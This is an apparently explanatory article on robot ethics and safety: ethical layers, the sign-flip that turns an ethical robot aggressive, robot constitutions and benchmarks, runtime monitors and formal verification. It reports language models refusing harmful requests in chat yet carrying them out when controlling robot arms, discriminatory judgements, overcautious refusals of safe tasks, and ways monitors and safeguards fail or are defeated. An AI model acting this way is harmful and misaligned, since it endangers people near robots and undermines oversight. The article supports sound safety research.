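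The team's example was an unmanned aircraft that has to land. They wanted it to use a public road only if no empty field was available. Using model checking, an automated form of formal verification, they confirmed that their ranking produced this behaviour for every combination of available plans.

Such a result depends on the labels being correct. If the planner labels a field as empty when a family is picnicking there, the agent will reason correctly from the wrong label and land on the family. Nallur makes the related criticism that the method assumes designers have foreseen the context in which the machine will operate. That assumption is a problem for software meant for exceptional circumstances.

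### Learning principles from experts

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson used a computer to infer from examples how principles rank against each other. They began with the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which people should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides them. In medicine these include respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The Andersons' program, MedEthEx, addressed a common conflict between these duties, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try to change the patient's mind.

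The program learned from cases that people had already answered in what the Andersons considered the ethically correct way. It used inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that fit a set of examples. Sharkey reports that it produced the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or mean giving up a great benefit.

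MedEthEx gives advice and the reasons for it. In an example from Nallur, a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. The program may treat the refusal as less than fully autonomous, because the patient might not foresee the consequences, so it advises the nurse to try again. The nurse can ignore the advice. The Andersons later built EthEl, which decides whether to remind patients to take their medicine and whether to report those who do not, and GenEth, which ranks a care robot's possible actions by ethical preference.

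The learned rule has the advantage of being short enough for a doctor to read and dispute. But someone must first judge how autonomous a feverish, frightened patient's refusal is, which is often the hardest part of the case. The rule can also be no better than the expert judgements it was learned from, so paternalistic experts would produce a paternalistic program. Nallur notes that the Andersons never tested MedEthEx with people in a real care setting.

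### Turning the same machinery to harm

Vanderelst and Winfield later adapted the consequence engine for humanoid robots. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), they described it as an "ethical layer" that generates possible actions, predicts and evaluates their outcomes, and can override the robot's normal controller. They argued that keeping this layer separate makes it easier to check, and that it can record the reasons for each decision. They then showed that someone could easily repurpose it to cause harm.

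*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) presents a scenario in which a robot helps its owner in a shell game, where a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. In the laboratory, two places on the floor stood in for the cups. One 60-centimetre humanoid robot played the human and headed for one of the places without being told which was correct. The other robot, the assistant, had this information. It could walk to either place, point to either place or do nothing, and its software assumed that the human would follow any advice it gave.

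The assistant predicted where each of them would end up after each action and gave each final position a score. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* gives the formula:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance from the wrong place. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong place itself and almost 1 at a distance of one metre. The two researchers then built three versions of the assistant by changing one line of code:

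- The ethical robot maximised the human's score.
- The competitive robot maximised its own score.
- The aggressive robot maximised the human's score multiplied by −1.

The ethical robot pointed to the correct place when the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left the human alone. The competitive robot went to the correct place itself, and blocked the human's path if the human was heading there too. The aggressive robot pointed the human away from the correct place, and did nothing when the human was already heading for the wrong one.

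The change was easy because it only required a minus sign in front of the robot's scores. If the human is heading for the wrong place, doing nothing scores about 0.08 and pointing to the correct place scores about 1, so the ethical robot points. With the minus sign, the scores become −0.08 and −1, so the robot does nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves call the result hardly surprising, because predicting what would help someone also reveals what would hurt them. Such a change could also happen by accident. Nallur warns that a typing error could completely reverse the priorities of a similar robot, which followed Asimov's laws.

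### Should a driverless car have an ethical layer?

In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield described ethical robots as a "pragmatic solution", including for driverless cars, as long as laws prevented misuse. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into such cars. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, or an owner or technician could choose bad settings. Worst of all, hackers could change the ethical settings of an entire fleet and turn the cars into weapons. Encryption would help, and so would switching off a car's ethical layer whenever a secure server could not confirm the rules, but neither would stop attackers determined enough to steal the keys.

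Their argument depends on the claim that explicit ethics makes a robot uniquely vulnerable, because a small number of rules then controls its behaviour. They accept that hackers can also attack ordinary driverless cars, but think these would be far harder to turn into weapons. This is doubtful, because a driverless car must predict where pedestrians will go whether or not it has an ethical layer, and if its planner uses weighted costs, one of them is the penalty for hitting a person. An attacker who could rewrite the ethical layer could probably rewrite that penalty too. The experiment showed what happens after someone changes the code, but did not compare how hard different designs are to break into.

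Putting the rules in one place also helps defenders, who then know what to lock, inspect and retest after every update. Vanderelst and Winfield listed these advantages in 2016. They also argued that it should be easier to specify what makes a good driver than what makes a good person, which would make driving one of the more promising uses for such a system.

The reversal result is a good reason to limit what an ethical layer can do. Someone malicious could do more harm with a layer that can steer the car than with one that can only make it brake more gently or slow down. But a car may sometimes need to swerve to save someone, which the limited layer couldn't make it do, and a hacked layer could still cause a crash by braking at the wrong moment.

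A more basic reason for doubt is that the experiments did not address the main difficulties of driving. The robots received the positions of the hole, the correct place and everyone nearby, whereas a driverless car has to detect hazards and people for itself. An ethical layer cannot protect a child the car has not detected. Carmakers have little reason to add such a layer, even a perfectly secure one, until someone shows that it prevents injuries that ordinary collision avoidance does not.

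### Dilemmas as tests

Few of these systems have faced demanding tests. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight library databases, followed up related work and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Over half the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest used tests or formal proofs in about equal numbers. Only about a quarter used a real or simulated robot, and few researchers published their code. The field had no benchmarks and no agreement on what counted as correct output.

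Nallur compared ten systems in more detail and reported user studies for three of them. According to this survey, researchers most often evaluated a system by simulating an ethical dilemma, usually the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Other researchers asked whether a robot should risk destruction to save an object from a burning room when it doesn't know how much the owner values the object, or whether a care robot may lie to persuade a patient to exercise.

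Dilemmas are convenient for engineers because they are the same for every machine and easy to simulate. But philosophers discuss these cases because people disagree about them, so there is no accepted answer to check the machine against. A program that steers the trolley towards one person shows only that it does what its programmers wanted. It also receives a complete description of the situation, including how many people are on each track, which no real machine has.

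Dilemmas are also unlike most of a robot's work. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that runaway trolleys are exceedingly rare, and that people largely agree about how to behave in many ordinary situations. They call for sets of typical cases from each field of work, with answers that experts in that field agree on. A test for a care robot might include a hundred ordinary requests from residents, such as one for a second dose of painkillers and one to keep a fall secret from the family. The maker could learn what to fix from the requests the robot handled badly.

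Evidence of use outside the laboratory is even scarcer, and in 2025 Czyszczoń still regarded explicit ethical agents as largely a research programme. It is unclear what became of the military governor. The technology writer Paul Hyman reports that Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use it. Arkin explained that researchers hand in a finished project and get "little or no feedback".

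### Safe robots or ethical ones?

Sharkey doubts that "ethical" is the right word for any of these machines. A robot that keeps another out of a hole needs to understand its physical surroundings, and Sharkey would call it safe rather than ethical. Moral competence matters in ambiguous situations that depend on social context, such as when a robot carer has to decide whether to stop an elderly man from going out. None of the four designs could tell whether he is confused or wants a walk. Sharkey fears that calling such machines ethical will encourage people to give them decisions the machines cannot handle, and to forget that humans remain responsible. Sharkey would prefer to keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding.

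Sharkey argues partly from biology that human morality may have grown out of pain, attachment and care for relatives, none of which a robot has. That matters for whether to praise or blame the robot, but someone affected by its decision needs the decision to be right, whatever the robot feels. The Andersons similarly distinguish being morally responsible from doing what is morally correct. Sharkey's practical argument is stronger, because robots built to reason about ethics had worked only in narrow settings, and a care home can often ask a person to decide instead.

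Tolmeijer and colleagues answer the general case for restricting machines by arguing that preventing them from acting is also a moral choice, and may give up real benefits, such as the traffic accidents that driverless cars could avoid. This is a fair argument for driverless cars but a weak one for giving them ethical reasoning, since most of the benefit would come from seeing well and braking in time.

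Sharkey also argued in 2017 that robots could not understand complicated social situations and were unlikely to do so soon. Language models have since weakened that claim. A robot controlled by one can describe a man at the door, suggest why he might be leaving and be given its principles in ordinary language, but it may still act badly in a situation it describes well.

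## Do robots controlled by language models obey written principles?

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed building Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English: "how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed this obstacle. An engineer can now type a principle into the software that controls a robot, and the software can explain what the principle means and whether a proposed action would break it. The robot may still disobey the principle, however. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models usually recognised danger in a written description but often carried out dangerous instructions when they controlled a robot arm.

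### How a language model controls a robot

A language model takes in text and generates text, and a vision-language model also takes in images or video. Something else has to turn the output into movement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes four ways of doing this. In direct control, the model chooses every low-level action, such as the force at a joint. It can also write a program that runs the robot, give instructions to a policy (software that has already learned to turn observations into movements), or supervise the training of a new policy. Speed is a particular problem for direct control. Anthropic paused its simulator between decisions because the models would otherwise have failed many tests just by reacting too slowly.

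In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, a model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") instructs a policy. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), ER 2 talks to people, monitors the room and plans tasks that last several minutes. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which converts images and instructions directly into motor commands. When someone asks for a watering can to go in a bin on the bottom shelf, the policy makes a humanoid robot walk to the table, pick up the can and carry it over.

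A written principle can enter such a system in four places. Suppose the maker of the household robot that carries hot drinks wants it to keep them away from small children:

- The engineers can put the principle in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with each request. This takes minutes, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.
- They can train the model on examples of cups, children and correct decisions. The model may then apply the principle more reliably, but nobody can open it up and read the rule.
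- They can add a separate check that examines each planned action and blocks the bad ones, which is a kind of runtime monitor.
- They can set a limit in the motor controller, such as a top speed near people. The limit holds whatever the model decides, but a controller that knows only speeds and distances cannot tell hot tea from cold water.

In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a separate check of this kind. It looks at a camera image together with the proposed action, because a pan on a stove may be harmless until the robot reaches across it. They trained it on 15,100 such pairs, some risky and some harmless. Choi and colleagues note that existing systems tend either to miss risks or to flag too many. The harmless pairs matter because owners will switch off a robot that keeps refusing safe tasks.

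Makers can combine all four. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), DeepMind's report on an earlier version, describes layers that include respectful conversation, reasoning about safety before acting, and low-level collision avoidance.

### Google DeepMind's robot constitution

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put in the model's prompt. DeepMind introduced one in *AutoRT* (2024), a system for gathering training data with many robots. A large model proposed tasks for each robot based on the robot's surroundings, then checked them against the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues thought that a handwritten list of rules like AutoRT's could not cover the huge variety of unusual situations a robot might meet.

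They therefore generated rules from examples. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices from videos of robots and people at work. A model suggested a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then invented several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. For the chainsaw picture, one rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because a demolition robot may have good reason to cut up a table with a chainsaw, while a robot butler clearing the dishes does not.

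The same process produced test questions. The team added others drawn from injury reports at about 100 American hospitals, along with a set of ethical dilemmas, and called the collection the ASIMOV benchmark. People supplied 1,140 answers for comparison.

A model assembled a constitution by going through the rules and adding only those that neither repeated nor conflicted with earlier ones. It could then imagine a case in which a rule gave a bad result and reword the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot surgeon from operating, because cutting into a patient injures them. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

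In the main test, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether an instruction was undesirable or, when given a constitution, whether the instruction violated that constitution. The score was the percentage of its answers that agreed with people's. In a second version, the team told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. This measured how much protection the written rules would offer if the model's own values were bad.

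| Constitution | Ordinary test | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two rules about being a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the bottom row, and most of the gain over the model without rules comes from the reversed test. In the ordinary test, the 128 rules added only about four percentage points, and two short rules did slightly better. Even this comparison somewhat favours the constitutions, because asking whether something is undesirable is vaguer than asking whether it breaks a rule.

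The long constitution is more useful when the model's values are unreliable. A model with a distorted idea of goodness will misapply a rule about being a good person, but it can still apply "do not exit the fenced area", which requires no idea of goodness. However, the 128 amended rules run to about 298,000 characters, as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should carefully review a constitution before using it, and few would finish reading this one. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters seems a much better compromise, since it still averaged 82.3%.

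Rules can also have unintended effects. In a live demonstration over video, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because another rule protected living things, an objection some people would consider correct. The team released the constitutions for research only. The scores measure answers to questions about scenes, not what robots do.

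### From general rules to physical limits

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) made ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark, and tested the leading models of September 2025 on it. Given written descriptions, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting how an action would affect the danger, with a top score of 74%. Accuracy in recognising risks was also lower in video than in text, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Opus 4.1.

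Another part of the benchmark comes closer to testing obedience. The model received a written limit, for example that its robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The limits were clear, but to apply them a model had to estimate weight, heat or grip from a picture. Opus 4.1 had more trouble with limits that depended on the robot's gripper than with any other kind, and GPT-5 broke them as often as any other kind.

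Training helped a model stay within its limits. Jindal and colleagues used 200 examples to teach it to list every object, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. In further training, they penalised it whenever it pointed to a forbidden object. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the major models they compared it with, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

Newer models score much higher on DeepMind's own tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for a company that sells AI customer-support agents, gives these figures from DeepMind's launch chart:

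| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, only a few months before ER 2. Although it was a specialist robotics model, it followed safety instructions far less often than general-purpose models did. A robot maker who tested a product with one version and shipped it with another would know little about how the product behaves. A score of 93% means about one error in every 14 judgements about whether someone is near, which is a good reason to give the robot a separate proximity sensor.

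DeepMind also introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada says measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe uses of the policy, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Utomo found no scores for it in the launch announcement, which leaves them to a separate technical report. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) criticises ASIMOV-2.0 as too general for the complicated behaviour of household robots, and *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model but does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

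### Discrimination and unlawful instructions

Principles for robots also cover fairness and respect for the law. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt and colleagues asked language models to make choices a robot might face around people, such as how close to stand, which facial expression to show, and whom to help in a rescue or at home. They varied characteristics in the description of the person, such as race, disability, nationality and religion. Models described "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

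The team also asked models to assess instructions that a robot might receive. The models accepted some that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, including instructions to take away a person's mobility aid. A robot that takes a walking frame from someone who cannot walk without it does them serious harm, even if it never touches them.

These were 2024 models answering in text, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current robot would make such choices. The method still matters because a benchmark that scores one scene at a time can miss discrimination. For example, a robot that keeps two metres from a visitor may seem polite when that scene is scored alone, even if it keeps only one metre from everyone else.

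### Refusing in conversation and complying with an arm

Judging a described scene correctly, refusing a harmful instruction, and moving safely are separate abilities. The ASIMOV questions mostly measure judgement. The best recent evidence on refusal comes from RoboHarm, a benchmark that compares how the same models respond to harmful requests in text and when they control a robot.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that, across all models and tasks, the models refused 73% of requests in ordinary text and 84% when the text presented the requests as addressed to a robot. Refusals fell to 25% when the models wrote programs to control the robot, and to 19% when they directed its hand or joints step by step.

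The researchers tested whether the models obeyed because they could not tell what was in front of the robot. They gave a model controlling the robot the same list of objects as in the text version. In text, the models refused the instructions involving a burner, a toaster and a brick in 172 of 210 attempts. With the same list and control of the robot, they never refused them.

The results on a physical robot were almost the same. Six models refused 72% of the requests in text but 18% of the 612 trials on the robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but neither refused any of their 201 trials on the robot.

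The models did refuse one instruction fairly often. Told to mutilate a human-shaped doll, they refused in 70 of 118 real trials. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested four of the RoboHarm instructions on a two-armed robot, with 20 trials for each model and instruction, and found that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused the doll instruction most of the time. This is a little odd, since a doll cannot be hurt and a mishandled burner can start a fire. The models may be reacting more to apparent violence than to danger.

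*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap. In its example, GPT-6 Astra recognised the hazard when researchers asked about an instruction to put a knife in a basket of toys, but went ahead with the task when it was controlling the robot. The control software repeatedly prompts the model for the next movement, but never for a judgement on whether the robot should be doing the task. The researchers propose prompting the model for that judgement separately, before the robot moves.

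This remedy is easy to add and probably worth adopting, but the evidence for it is limited. The study covered one model on one robot and tried the check only on recorded images from the start of each task, so the check might miss a danger that arises later. The researchers also did not test the simplest alternative, a sentence in the prompt telling the model to make sure its actions are safe. Until someone does, it is hard to say how much of the gap a written principle could close by itself.

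### Why good judgement does not guarantee safe movement

Suppose a robot is pouring coffee. Its model knows that hot coffee scalds and would refuse to hand a cup to a toddler, but it must also stop pouring at the right moment. Hansen and Xu (2026) use this task in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* to explain a test in which the model has to find the moment in a video when something important happens. ER 2's average error was 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second and the robot stops that long after the cup is full, about 48 millilitres will spill, perhaps onto someone's hand. Because this error is one of timing, a scale under the cup would prevent more burns than another rule in the robot's constitution.

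The policy that moves the arm can also fail. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics 2 picked things up from the floor with a humanoid robot in 45.7% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%. Most such failures are harmless, but a robot that fails this often should not carry glass. *LEASH* (2026), which tests current models with and without an added safety layer, likewise attributes some of the harm to unstable motion rather than bad judgement.

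Benchmarks have begun to measure movement directly. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks a robot's recorded path against up to eight kinds of safety constraint and counts a run as safe only if it meets every one that applies, so a robot can complete its task and still be counted as unsafe. The thresholds must come from physical references, safety standards, hardware limits or earlier benchmarks, so that nobody can set them to suit the robot under test. The benchmark does not yet cover closeness to people, heat damage or real spills, so it would not detect that a robot had scalded someone's hand.

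A robot should also stay still when nobody has asked it to do anything. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines what vision-language-action models do without a usable instruction. A version of one such model, GR00T N1.7, completed its usual task in 6.5% of runs when the instruction was blank. This figure counts only completed tasks, so the robot may have moved in other runs too. The paper argues that the model itself should have to decide each time whether to start.

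### Robots outside the laboratory

The clearest commercial example is Spot, the four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells for jobs such as inspecting industrial sites. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that ER 1.6 would help Spot read instruments and handle problems on its own. The same version later scored 47.2% for following safety instructions, although reading gauges is one of the safer tasks for a robot. Hansen and Xu also describe a demonstration in which ER 2 directs Spot to fetch a snack by calling the robot's existing walking and gripping functions.

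Spot's obstacle avoidance and its emergency stop, which cuts power to the motors, do not depend on the language model. They can prevent a collision after the model makes a bad decision, but they would not stop Spot from gently placing a knife among the toys. Sermanet and colleagues note that adversarial instructions have also defeated the safeguards on some commercial robots.

Humanoid robots are further from ordinary use, and safety standards for them are still being developed. DeepMind offers the Gemini Robotics 2 policy only to early-access partners, and Utomo describes the humanoid in its demonstrations, Apptronik's Apollo 2, as a platform for collecting data rather than a commercial product. Any developer, however, can connect ER 2 to a robot. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including health care, transport and any other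 work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which on a strict reading includes carrying hot drinks around a house with children in it.

According to Utomo, the documentation also makes developers responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe. A small company that builds a home robot on ER 2 would therefore have to provide most of the protection itself, including proximity sensors, speed limits and an emergency stop. Buyers may struggle to find out how well these protections work. Utomo looked for success rates on individual tasks from other humanoid makers and found that Figure and Tesla had published none.

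## What can proofs and tests show before release?

Before release, a robot's maker has four main sources of evidence about whether the robot will behave as promised. The maker can prove mathematically that the software follows a rule, add a monitor that takes over when the main software errs, test the robot in simulated and staged situations, or run it long enough to estimate how often it fails. All four depend on assumptions about the world outside the software, and these assumptions are usually the weakest part of the evidence.

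### Checking every possible state

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Model checking automates the proof by examining every state the model can reach.

In a simple example, a warehouse cart is either moving or stopped. A person is in one of three zones (far from the cart, close to it or touching it) and can move at most one zone in each time step. The cart must never be moving while the person is touching it. At the start, the cart is moving and the person is far away.

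Suppose the engineers first program the cart to stop when someone touches it. The model checker soon finds a way to break the property. The person comes close, the cart keeps moving because nobody is touching it yet, and in the next step the person touches the moving cart. The engineers therefore change the rule, so that the cart stops whenever anyone is close or touching and moves otherwise. The model checker starts again and lists everything that can now happen:

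| Current state | Cart's decision | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, person far | Move | Moving, far; moving, close |
| Moving, person close | Stop | Stopped, far; stopped, close; stopped, touching |
| Stopped, person far | Move | Moving, far; moving, close |
| Stopped, person close | Stop | Stopped, far; stopped, close; stopped, touching |
| Stopped, person touching | Stop | Stopped, close; stopped, touching |

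Every state in the last column already has its own row, so the list is complete, and it does not include "moving, touching". This proves the property for runs of any length, which no number of trials with a real cart could do.

But the proof applies only to the model. A child who runs from far away to touching in a single step can still collide with the moving cart. The table also treats the person's real position and detected position as the same. If the engineers model them separately and allow the sensor to report "far" when someone is close, the model checker finds a collision at once. They can restore the proof by assuming a limit on the sensor's errors, such as a maximum number of misses in a row, and widening the stopping zone to match. They then have to test whether the real sensor stays within that limit.

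The other difficulty is the number of situations to check. The cart has only six combinations of movement and distance, but twenty yes-or-no facts about a scene give more than a million, and each further fact doubles the number. So engineers usually have to check a simplified model of the world.

### What was proved about the consequence engine

Dennis and colleagues had to simplify in this way when they rebuilt the consequence engine, the software that steers a robot into the path of someone heading for a hole. They replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two "humans" started along one side. In each time step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The team used a model checker called AJPF, which explores every possible run of the program itself. This avoids the risk of making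 a mistake when translating the program into a separate model.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved, for both humans, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that this human has fallen into the hole. The team then exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM showed that the first human never fell in, but the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875.

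The two results are consistent. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, because it could not tell that anyone was in danger until they had moved. By the time the second human was at risk, the hole lay between that human and the robot, so the robot had no safe path and the proved property did not apply. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it cannot avoid a move that will leave it unable to help later. The 72% figure is specific to this crude grid and does not predict how often a physical robot would fail. But anyone who read only the theorem about rescues would have expected far fewer falls.

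The team also checked the engine in isolation, giving it four unnamed actions that could each lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides or the robot collides. In all 65,536 cases, the engine chose an action predicted to make the human fall into the hole only when the other three actions were also predicted to do so. This is strong evidence that the programmers encoded their priorities correctly.

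These proofs concern the robot's beliefs, meaning the information stored in its software. If someone covers the robot's camera, the robot will never believe that anyone is in danger or has fallen, so it will satisfy the rescue property even if both humans fall into the hole.

The rule itself can also be wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a smart home designed to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. In a fire at night, the home was supposed to turn on the lights so that people could see, and then evacuate them. The designers had valued people's safety at +10 and the lights at −1, because lights use electricity. This made turning on the lights a slightly bad means to a good end, so the software followed the principle exactly and ruled out the evacuation.

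Each number looked reasonable, and a resident might easily have approved the list. The paper therefore recommends checking both that the program follows the chosen theory and that it does the right thing in specific situations where the answer is agreed. For example, it should always evacuate a burning house.

### Proofs about learned controllers

A neural network that controls a robot is harder to check than a list of rules. Its inputs are continuous measurements, and its output depends on thousands or millions of numbers learned in training. Verification tools therefore check a whole range of inputs at once. For example, if one unit of the network calculates 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, its result must lie between 1 and 4. By calculating such limits through every layer, a tool might prove that a network never outputs a command to accelerate when the vehicle ahead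 is less than five metres away. The field is now established, and its regular contest between tools reached its seventh edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

A proof about the network alone does not show that the robot stays safe, because each command changes the robot's position and therefore the network's next input. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, explains how researchers have tried to account for this. Some tools calculate every position the robot could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. They have to approximate, and the errors build up, so their guarantees cover only a limited time. If the calculated range of positions grows by 10% at each step, a range one centimetre wide becomes more than a metre wide after 50 steps. The tool can then no longer rule out a collision, even if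 the robot would never come close to one.

A barrier certificate can guarantee that a controller stays safe for unlimited time. It consists of a mathematical boundary around a set of safe states and a proof that no step the controller takes can cross it. In a related method called VerSAILLE, engineers first prove that a set of permitted actions is safe, and then show that the neural network always chooses from this set. The guarantee then holds however long the network runs. Researchers have demonstrated VerSAILLE on test problems in aircraft collision avoidance.

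Other recent work uses verification during development instead of leaving it to the end. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) brings the calculation of reachable positions into learning and planning, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses verification to guide repairs to a controller. This is sensible, because a maker that learns of a fault only at the end will be tempted to argue that it doesn't matter.

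All these methods need equations for how the machine moves and a mathematical description of what counts as unsafe. Engineers can write both for aircraft that must stay a certain distance apart, but not for the images a driverless car receives, because nobody has a mathematical definition of every picture that contains a child. For now, most proofs about learned controllers cover only what happens after perception.

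### A simple controller that can take over

If engineers cannot prove that a complex planner is safe, they can let a simpler component stop it. In the usual design, the complex software, or "doer", proposes a manoeuvre, and a runtime monitor, or "checker", examines it. If the monitor rejects the manoeuvre, a simple "fallback" controller brings the machine to a safe state. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a driverless car with this design as its example.

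Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres a second, takes a quarter of a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers half a metre before it starts to brake and another metre while braking, so it needs 1.5 metres to stop. Before each movement, the monitor checks that the path is clear for at least that distance plus a margin. If it isn't, the fallback applies the brakes. Engineers can verify the monitor completely because it is only a few lines of arithmetic, even though the planner may contain millions of learned numbers.

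The design has two weaknesses. A monitor that uses the same camera as the planner will probably miss the same people, so it needs a sensor that fails in different circumstances. The robot also needs a safe state to fall back to, and stopping is not always safe. It is usually right for a delivery robot in a corridor, but not for one on a level crossing, and a care robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient may leave the patient suspended.

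Engineers must also decide how readily the monitor should intervene. In this invented example, a robot makes a million decisions, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Monitor's setting | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Relaxed | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The cautious setting misses far fewer dangers, but about ten in every eleven of its interventions are unnecessary. On a driverless bus, an unnecessary intervention might be an emergency stop that throws a standing passenger to the floor. Frequent false alarms also give staff a reason to switch the monitor off. The principle of protecting people does not determine which setting to choose, because people can get hurt either way. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better sensor could reduce both.

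To choose well, a company has to know how often each kind of error occurs, which is hard to measure. Engineers can watch what happens when the monitor lets a manoeuvre go ahead, but if it brakes and nobody is hurt, they cannot tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulation, and that the answer then depends on the simulation.

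Their made-up log shows how fine the judgement can be. In one entry, the monitor intervenes when an object is 22.4 metres ahead and the car is closing on it at 7.3 metres a second, which is a false alarm. Two entries later, the closing speed is the same and the object is 20.9 metres ahead, but the monitor doesn't intervene when it should have. At that speed, the gap shrinks from the first distance to the second in about 0.2 seconds.

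Salako and Muhammad also imagine 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A company that had recorded only "four failures" could not tell how many were false alarms and how many were missed dangers. They show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such incomplete records, even when they try to be cautious. Recording the type of every failure takes little effort, and a regulator should probably require it.

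### Choosing scenarios

Engineers can wait a long time for a pedestrian to step out from behind a van, or they can stage it. In scenario testing they create such situations on purpose, in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set out the usual four levels of description:

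- A functional scenario is in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van".
- An abstract scenario puts this into a form that a computer can read.
- A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h and a walking speed of 0.5 to 3 metres a second.
- A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as 42 km/h and 1.4 metres a second, and is ready to run.

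Varying eight quantities over ten values each gives 100 million concrete scenarios, which would take more than three years to run at one per second. Testers therefore divide the possibilities into groups and try at least one case from each, or use an algorithm to search for the cases most likely to make the car fail.

Coverage is the share of these groups that the tests have reached. It helps testers find gaps, but the groups are partly arbitrary. If testers divide speed into bands of 10 km/h, a single run at 32 km/h covers the band from 30 to 40, even if the car hits the pedestrian at any speed above 37. Zhao and colleagues stress that a company can reach 100% coverage and still not know how likely its car is to crash.

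To estimate that, the company also needs to know how common each kind of situation is. The overall chance of failure in a randomly chosen situation is

θ = θ₁·w₁ + θ₂·w₂ + … + θₙ·wₙ

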